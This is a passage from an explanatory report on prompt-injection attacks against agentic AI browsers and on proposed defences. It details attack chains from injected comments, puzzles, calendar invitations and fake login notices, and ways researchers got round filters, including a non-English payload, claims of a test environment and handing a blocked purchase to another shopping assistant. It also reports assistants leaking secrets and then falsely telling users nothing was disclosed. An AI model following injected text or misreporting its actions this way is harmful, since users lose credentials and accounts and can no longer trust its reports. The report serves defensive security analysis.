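SOPGuard checks text when the assistant calls a tool for typing. Wang and colleagues do not describe a similar check when the assistant opens a web address, although many of the leaks since 2023 sent data out this way. The gap looks easy to narrow, because a browser could treat each address as text written to the server at that address. A booking reference at the end of an attacker's address would then trigger the same warning as typing it would.

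A check of the labels would still let fixed links through. When ChatGPT spelled out private text with prepared links, every address came from the attacker, so each would carry only the attacker's label. The private information was in the choice of links. Labels on text don't capture this kind of leak, which computer scientists call an implicit flow.

Origin labels stay fairly accurate through ordinary paraphrase. The researchers compared SOPGuard's labels with human annotators' judgments of which origins each derived statement depended on. The score was the number of origins in both sets divided by the number in either, so naming only one of two correct origins scores 0.5. With data from two to ten sites, GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse. Many errors are harmless because a leak still triggers the warning as long as one foreign origin remains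 in the set.

Deliberate disguise is a harder test, because the model decides where a sentence came from, and a stranger's text may influence that decision. Wang and colleagues tested injected text that was also designed to mislead the labelling by making the private data appear to come from the sink page. In 100 sampled cases this hardly raised the violation rate, even with many more rounds of rewriting. The same text has to trick the model twice, which is difficult. But the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks are possible, and they did not test attacks on the statements an assistant produces before it reaches the sink page. SOPGuard's comparison of origins is deterministic, but its labels depend partly on a model's judgement.

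Wang and colleagues report no test of whether ordinary users would approve transfers out of habit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research in which people often failed to notice warnings and grew careless when prompts were frequent. SOPGuard's pop-up names both sites, so "airline to Reddit" should surprise someone who asked for a travel tip. But the same pop-up appears for legitimate transfers, and a user who often has the assistant copy delivery addresses into messages will see it regularly.

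SOPGuard also compares only origins, so it would not stop an assistant from copying a private Reddit message into a public Reddit comment.

### What other designs would have done to the Reddit comment

Brave's attack on Comet is a good test for such designs because it crossed several sites after the user asked only for a summary. Following instructions in a Reddit comment, the assistant got the user's email address from her Perplexity account, requested a password on Perplexity's login page, read the password in Gmail, and posted it on Reddit with the address.

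SOPGuard would have interrupted the attack twice. The login page was at `perplexity.ai.`, with a final full stop, which makes it a different origin from the account page. The first warning would have been about moving data from Perplexity to what looked like the same site, so the user might well have approved it. The second, about moving data from Gmail to Reddit, would have been much more alarming.

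Google limits which sites the assistant can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists frames and user reviews among the places where injected text can appear. One of Chrome's defences is Agent Origin Sets. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, each task gets one list of origins that the assistant may only read and another of origins where it may also act. If a user asks for a summary of a Reddit thread, Reddit should be on the read-only list and Gmail on neither, so the Comet attack would have failed at its first move to another site. A second model, which doesn't see the untrusted pages, also checks each proposed action against the user's goal, much as Brave recommended after the Comet attack.

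The protection depends on how Chrome decides which sites a task needs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner write that it is unclear how Chrome does this and how well the decision withstands malicious input. If the user had asked for help with her email and a Reddit thread together, both sites would have been on the lists. They also found Gemini reading frames from other origins weeks after Google's announcement. Chrome may have classified their test frames as relevant to the task, or it may not yet have applied the lists to frames.

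Brave's separate profile for agentic browsing protects users without relying on a judgment of relevance. An assistant that obeyed the comment would have reached Perplexity and Gmail without the user's logins and found nothing to steal. The protection weakens with each account the user adds to the profile.

In ceLLMate, a research design from December 2025, each website publishes a description of what requests to its server mean and a policy on which of them an assistant may make. The Comet attack depended on three sites, so a rule at any one of them would have been enough to stop it. For example, Perplexity could have barred assistants from requesting login passwords, or Reddit could have barred them from posting without the user's approval. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that this places a burden on web developers and works only if the policies are correct. Users' protection would therefore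 depend on which sites had written good rules.

CaMeL, the design that Willison noted was missing from Brave's list, separates planning from reading. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted content but cannot use any tools. For a summary, the program would fetch the thread, pass it to the reading model and show the user the result. A comment could falsify the summary but could not make the program open Gmail, because the program contains no step that does so. ChatGPT also used two models, but its main model later read the page reader's output, which allowed the attack to reach it. CaMeL's planning model never reads the reading model's output, and the software tracks where each value came from before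 a tool uses it.

The planner has to write the program in advance, which can be difficult in a browser. A summary is easy to plan, but booking the cheapest suitable room on an unfamiliar site is much harder because each step depends on what the last page contained.

The newest of these proposals, Iqbal's *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), appeared in October. It uses the fact that browsers already track what each element of a page can do. A link can open an address and a button can submit a form, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever its wording. Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time and asks whether the task requires an action on it. Ordinary software then permits only actions that the element supports. A paragraph that tells the model to click the "Buy" button therefore has no effect, because the model isn't being asked about that button when it reads the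 paragraph. INTACT also records which company's script created each element, and asks the user before acting on anything from a third party.

Iqbal tested this on 1,091 real web pages, with one attack inserted in each, and instructed the model to obey injected text. An ordinary planner followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent got through, and only as requests for the user's consent. On the same pages without attacks, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no such request, which makes users less likely to approve requests out of habit. The main drawback is speed, since planning a task took a median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would cut this to about 12 seconds. The tests stopped at the plan, so they didn't measure how many tasks an assistant would have completed.

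INTACT trusts whatever a site's own server delivers, and Reddit's server delivers the comments, so INTACT would treat a stranger's comment as Reddit's own content. Showing elements one at a time would still have helped, because a plain comment can't open an account page. But the assistant could click a link inside the comment, and INTACT would not ask the user first. Iqbal also excludes attacks that span several pages, as the Reddit attack did, and tested only requests that end in an action, whereas the Comet user wanted a summary.

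Iqbal describes two designs from July 2026 that try to distinguish a comment from the rest of the page. In Untrusted Content Masking, the site's owner or a model marks the regions that hold untrusted text. In Prismata, a model works out from the page's markup whether the developer, a user or an outside company wrote each element. Either design could restrict a comment even though the comment has the same origin as the page. Both are vulnerable when a label is missed. In Untrusted Content Masking, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0 to 6 per cent.

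### Choices that give a secret away

Most of these designs check for an attacker's instructions or for private text being sent out. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies leaks that involve neither.

In one example, a user asks her assistant to look up her role in a trade union's list of members, then to register her for a community event. The event's site lets people register through one of several organisations, including her union, or without one. The page has no question about her membership, and registering without an organisation works just as well. But if the assistant picks the union, the site logs that choice, and whoever runs the site can infer that she is a member.

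The benchmark has 20 such scenarios, with secrets ranging from occupations to subscription plans. In every session the user told the assistant not to tell any website about her other accounts or personal details. Six models were tested, all running in the same open-source agent. The assistant chose the matching option in 61.1 per cent of the 7,630 sessions in which it had a chance to learn a secret.

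Shahriar and colleagues changed the secret and shuffled the options, which ruled out a general preference for certain options as the explanation for this result. Assistants picked a given option only 1.2 per cent of the time when the user's secret was a different one. When the assistant skipped the first site and so knew no secret, it chose the neutral option 87.2 per cent of the time, against 31.2 per cent when it had visited that site.

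The models often identified the information as private. In 1,383 sessions, the assistant wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it leaked the secret in 56.7 per cent of them. It seems to have treated the instruction as a ban only on typing the secret. After more than a third of the leaks, the assistant told the user that it had disclosed nothing. In one session, Claude opened the guide for Premium subscribers and then explained that it had "only used that information internally to pick the correct guide".

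Assistants revealed some secrets much less often than others. They seldom revealed the user's bank or health provider, perhaps because choosing one looked more obviously like disclosing an account.

These results don't contradict SOPBench, where assistants that visited separate pages leaked nothing without injected text. Wang and colleagues counted only private data that an assistant typed. SOPGuard would find no foreign label on the union's name because the name was already on the event site's page. Both sites would belong on Chrome's lists because the user had asked for both.

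The test sites were simple and their options closely matched the possible secrets, so 61.1 per cent is probably higher than the rate in ordinary browsing. The information also goes to the site's operator, in a log that a commenter usually cannot read. But an attacker can build a site with suitable options, much as Ayush Paul did with his coffee shop, and its pages would contain no injected text for a filter to find.

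Shahriar and colleagues suggest that assistants should choose the general option when it is enough for the task, and carry less information from one task to the next. Their data support the second suggestion. When the first task required the secret, assistants wrote it in their notes in 93.3 per cent of sessions, and usually gave it away once it was there. When the task did not require the secret, they wrote it down in 25.5 per cent. Clearing the notes between sites would prevent many of these leaks, but the assistant could then no longer compare prices across sites.

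## June to December 2026: new attacks on strengthened products

In the summer of 2026, most of the designs for keeping sites apart were still at the research stage. Products relied on the measures that vendors had added over the winter, mainly better-trained models, classifiers and requests for confirmation. LayerX and Zenity, which both sell security products, published attacks on these products in June and August.

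Testers had reported many of these attacks months before publication. LayerX reported its attack on ChatGPT Atlas on 30 October 2025, nine days after the browser's launch, and Zenity reported its Atlas findings in January 2026. Some results may therefore describe the products before the winter's improvements reached users.

### A theft presented as a puzzle

On 29 June 2026, LayerX published a test of five agentic browsers and Anthropic's Chrome extension. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked each assistant to solve it. Once an assistant had worked out the rule, the page displayed instructions to open another address on the same site and copy a "code" from a text box. That address redirected to the user's logged-in work account on GitHub, and the code was a username and password for controlling another computer remotely. All six assistants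 copied the credentials and gave them to the puzzle page.

The credentials were in a harmless text file that LayerX had prepared, so nobody lost anything. But the assistants took the file from a logged-in account, and LayerX says none of them identified this as a breach of their safety rules.

The injected text was on a page the attacker owned. A Reddit commenter could post a link to such a puzzle, but could not use a comment to build one that responds to answers and redirects the visitor. The user also had to ask her assistant to play. The test therefore doesn't show that a comment could do the same.

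LayerX says the attack works because an assistant applies its safety rules to the real world and drops them once it accepts that it is in a game. This may be right, but LayerX does not report testing a page that used the redirect without the game. In April 2025, Trail of Bits had used a similar redirect to lead Comet to a user's Gmail, from a page that had no game and only claimed to need some text for verification.

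| Product | Reported to vendor | Vendor's response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored the report |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed the flaw |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Tried to fix the flaw, but the patch failed |

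The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported that most of the products still fall for the attack, but LayerX's list doesn't establish this. The list records how the vendors replied and gives no results from a new test in June.

LayerX recommends that an assistant ask the user before it copies anything from a logged-in account. Most confirmation requests come later, when data is about to leave. A user who had asked for help with a puzzle would probably be surprised by a question about her GitHub files.

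### Emails, invitations and a link on X

Zenity first disclosed attacks on Comet in March 2026. On 5 August it presented a much larger set at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the company had found more than 20 security problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning the user doesn't click on anything malicious, but the user still has to give the assistant a task, so most of the attacks would count as drive-by attacks.

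| Product | Where the injected text was | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | On the attacker's page, behind a link posted on X | Sent a message to every WhatsApp contact |
| Comet | In a calendar invitation | Read local files and took over a password manager |
| Claude for Chrome | In an email | Leaked Gmail messages and shared the user's Google Drive |
| Edge with Copilot | In a calendar invitation | Opened a site that ran malware |

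In the Atlas case, the user asked the assistant to sign up for a newsletter through a link on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions to open WhatsApp Web, where the user was logged in, and send all her contacts a message urging them to sign up too. The attack could spread from one person to the next, like the forwarded email in Greshake and colleagues' 2023 mock-up. It did not send the attacker any private data, but an assistant that can write messages in someone's WhatsApp account can presumably also read the chats there.

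The post on X contained only the link. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* describes it as appearing under a popular post, where many people would see it. An attacker can use a busy thread to attract visitors while keeping the injected text on his own page, out of reach of X's moderators. But the attack requires the assistant to open the link, so it is weaker evidence about comments than Brave's attack through Reddit, where the comment itself contained the instructions.

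Zenity used several methods to get past Atlas's safeguards. Gulf News reports that the filters caught only threats in English, so the researchers presumably wrote in another language. They also blended their instructions with the user's own request, which Zenity calls intent collision, and told the assistant that it was in a test environment with fictitious WhatsApp users. Like LayerX's game, this last claim suggests that the assistant's actions have no real consequences.

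The calendar and email cases are closer to an attack by comment, because the attacker needs no page of his own and writes in a box on somebody else's service, with whatever formatting that service allows. An invitation that looked like an ordinary meeting request led Comet to the user's files and her unlocked 1Password extension. Comet took the stored passwords and changed the master password, which locked her out. In another demonstration, an invitation gave the attacker control of the whole computer in about five seconds. SC Media reports that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw behind that takeover. But Notebookcheck reports that Zenity twice got around Perplexity's block on local files.

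In the Claude for Chrome attack, the user only asked for a summary of her inbox. The assistant leaked her mail and let the attacker take over her Slack, X and Claude accounts. It could get through logins that require a one-time code by waiting for the code to arrive in her mailbox, much as Comet had done with Perplexity's login password a year earlier. Notebookcheck says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before it acts, but doesn't say whether the user approved the requests or Claude failed to make them. Clearer wording might reduce careless approvals, but it could not help if the requests never appeared.

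Some of these attacks exposed private files by changing a setting, without sending the files anywhere. Claude shared the user's Google Drive with the attacker, and Atlas made private GitHub projects public. The attacker could then read the files on Google's or GitHub's own site. A check on web addresses would not flag a visit to GitHub. SOPGuard compares the origins of the text an assistant types, so it would not block a click on the button that makes a project public. A fixed rule that only the user may change who can see a file would stop such a leak.

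### A purchase that another assistant completed

OpenAI's safeguards did stop one of Zenity's attacks at the last step. Atlas had put a tablet in the cart of a signed-in Amazon account and added a new delivery address, but it would not complete the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus did so, and they did not need to inject anything to persuade it. (SC Media describes the purchase differently, as a cheap item that Rufus swapped for an Xbox.)

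Amazon had no obvious reason to refuse, since the request came from the customer's account. Bankrbot had made a similar mistake in May, when it treated a stranger's order as Grok's own. OpenAI's safeguard evidently recognised a checkout page but not a chat message with the same effect. Closing that gap would require OpenAI to predict everything a site's assistant can do on request, or Amazon to make customers confirm in a way that another assistant cannot.

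### Google's repairs

Google was the only one of the five vendors to fix every flaw that Zenity reported to it, and it paid the researchers a $1,000 reward. SC Media writes that the researchers could not get Gemini to interfere with local files, and could make it open a malicious address only by supplying the address in pieces, which Gemini put together. In one demonstration, however, Gemini deleted servers that the user rented from Amazon.

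SC Media considers Chrome with Gemini the only product that did well in the tests, whereas Gulf News reports that the researchers found Atlas's protections the strongest. The accounts give no success rates, so readers can't tell which ranking is right. A vendor's willingness to make repairs also doesn't show how well its product resisted the attacks.

A malicious site could also plant false entries in the browsing history of all five browsers by rapidly opening a series of addresses. An assistant that later summarises the history treats these entries as pages the user chose to visit, and they remain until the user deletes them. This attack, too, requires a page that the attacker owns.

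### A login notice instead of a command

Most injected text gives the assistant an order, and many filters look for such orders. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested text that looks like an ordinary notice asking visitors to log in before they continue.

The researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each one, with a short statement, a login button and a close button. The login button led to their own page, which asked for personal details. They had a language model write a statement to suit each page, and two other models predict whether an agent would click the login button. The prompt for one of these two models included a warning about suspicious instructions. If either model predicted no click, the researchers had the statement rewritten. They did not use any knowledge of the user's task or of the agent they would test.

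The agents then received 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information on the page, along with made-up personal details about the user. An attack succeeded if the agent typed some of those details into the fake login form.

| Test | Clicked the login button | Typed in private details |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, all in the agent program Browser-Use | 93% | 86% |
| Three agent programs, all using GPT-4o | 84% to 94% | 68% to 89%, average 79% |

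The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. With every model, each of the 80 pages produced at least one leak within nine attempts.

The agents that clicked the button but did not leak data rarely seem to have become suspicious. GPT-4o and DeepSeek often left the form incomplete, stopped early or went back to the user's task. Guo and colleagues suggest that Skyvern, a program that uses separate components to plan, act and check progress, may have kept trying to log in because the login had become part of its plan. This fits the warning in the WASP study that agents would complete more attacks as they became better at completing tasks.

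The high rates are for open-source agents tested without the safeguards of a commercial browser, and GPT-4o was already two years old. The agents also had the user's details in their context from the start. In practice, a password may be in a password manager, which normally offers it only on the site where the user saved it, and not on a copy of that site at another address. This check does not protect a password that is already in the agent's context.

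LoginTrap requires the attacker to own the page. A commenter cannot add a pop-up to someone else's site, but could post a link and write that readers need to log in there. The study did not test whether such a comment would work.

These notices don't ask the assistant to ignore anything, so a filter that searches for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would miss them. A filter that looked for login notices would constantly flag honest sites, since a survey cited by Guo and colleagues found login pages on 358,900 of the million most visited domains. It would be more useful to check whether the user's task requires an account and whether the login page belongs to the service that issued the account. The second check compares addresses, so it doesn't depend on wording. Guo and colleagues say that warning the agent and supervising its actions reduced the leaks without eliminating them,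 but they give no figures.

### What counts as a vulnerability

When Zenity reported its attacks, some vendors replied that they could not reproduce them, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. Others said the behaviour was intended, and Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, partly agrees. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) notes that Atlas can cross the same-origin policy, Comet can open local files and Claude can run scripts on any site, and he calls these "design choices, not vulnerabilities". CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* quotes him as saying, "This is not a bug we can patch away." Vendors treat the intended design as a reason not to fix the behaviour, but Bargury concludes that the design is wrong.

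OpenAI had taken the vendors' side of this argument when it declined the University of Washington team's report because it lacked an end-to-end attack. There is a reasonable case for requiring one. Security teams receive more reports than they can investigate, and a complete attack shows that a danger is real and gives them something to test a fix against. People also use these products to move information between sites, so a vendor can't treat every such transfer as a flaw.

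Still, the standard suits ordinary software better than language models. If an attack works 10 per cent of the time, a vendor who tries it ten times has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so "could not reproduce" is weak evidence that a product is safe. Receiving a complete attack may also lead the vendor to block only that attack, and Anthropic's failed patch and Perplexity's two show that this may achieve little. For this reason, Trail of Bits treats the missing isolation between sites as the underlying flaw.

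In early 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated, without a working injection, that Claude's ability to run scripts was dangerous. The vendor waited, and by August Zenity had based one of its six families of attack on the same tool. Vendors also turned down some of the complete attacks that Zenity supplied, so even a working attack did not guarantee a repair.

A better test might be to tell the model to obey the page, as Iqbal did with INTACT, and see what the surrounding software still prevents. An attacker who found wording that made the model obey could do anything the software doesn't prevent. Vendors could then judge the software's protections without waiting for someone to find that wording, and researchers would have to show a specific harm that the software permits, not just a missing rule. Browser makers already accept this type of report for ordinary web pages, treating a way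 around the same-origin policy as a security bug even if nobody has used it in an attack.

### The end of Atlas

OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on 21 October 2025. On 9 July 2026, it announced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* that it would withdraw Atlas, and *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August as the last day. OpenAI's later help page, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, confirms that Atlas is no longer available. The browser lasted 292 days, or about nine and a half months. SC Media's figure of 20 months is wrong.

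OpenAI said it was ending Atlas because it was moving the browser's functions into ChatGPT. It did not mention prompt injection or any other security problem. The evidence for a commercial motive is stronger than for a security one, although SC Media called Atlas "vulnerability-plagued" when reporting its end. PPC Land cites HUMAN Security data in which Atlas accounted for 20.3 per cent of measured AI agent traffic in May 2026, and Comet for about 47 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider effort to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic.

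OpenAI's replacements for Atlas are a new ChatGPT desktop app with a built-in browser and an updated Chrome extension that lets people use ChatGPT in a sidebar. They can reach more of the user's data than Atlas could. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the Atlas agent could not download files, open other programs or read the computer's file system. The new app can download files and, with the user's permission, work with local files and desktop programs. Gulf News reported that OpenAI, responding to Zenity's findings, said the protections it had added to Atlas now cover browsing in the app. OpenAI has also introduced Auto-review, in which a model examines important actions involving connected tools before they happen. This may catch many attacks, but it again relies on a model's judgement.

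Withdrawing a browser can still make its users safer in a different way. Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security patches for Chromium, the open-source software that most of them share with Chrome. An attacker could use injected text to send the assistant in an outdated browser to a page that exploits a known bug. People who move from Atlas to the Chrome extension at least get Google's patches.

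### Products that still use the user's logins

By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered both a browser inside their own app and an extension that works in the user's normal Chrome, according to Hall in *OpenAI explains what will happen when ChatGPT Atlas shuts down this weekend*. The table combines his account with the products that Zenity tested and the version Brave was testing in May.

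| Product | Logins the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Those already in the user's Chrome profile |
| Claude for Chrome | Those already in the user's Chrome profile |
| Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot | Those already in the browser, within the vendor's limits on each task |
| Comet | Those already in the browser |
| Browser in the ChatGPT desktop app | Those the user adds there, which the app then keeps |
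| Browser in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Anthropic isolates it from the rest of the system |
| Brave's agentic browsing | Only those the user adds to a separate profile |

The products in the first four rows read strangers' text while they have access to the user's accounts, as soon as she starts using them on the open web. The ChatGPT app is safer on the first day, since she has not yet signed in to anything there. But its browser supports saved passwords and stays logged in between sessions, so after a few months it may be signed in to nearly as many accounts as her normal browser. OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need an existing login, which are also the tasks where a leak could do the most harm.

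An assistant can also reach private accounts without a browser login. ChatGPT's plugins connect it to email, calendars and file storage, and MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) includes a notice that OpenAI added iCloud Mail and Calendar on 27 October. ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can use these connections together with the browser. One of OpenAI's examples checks websites every morning, summarises any changes and sends a report. If one of those sites has a comment section and the user has connected her email, the assistant reads strangers' text with access to her messages and a way to send them, possibly while she is away from her computer.
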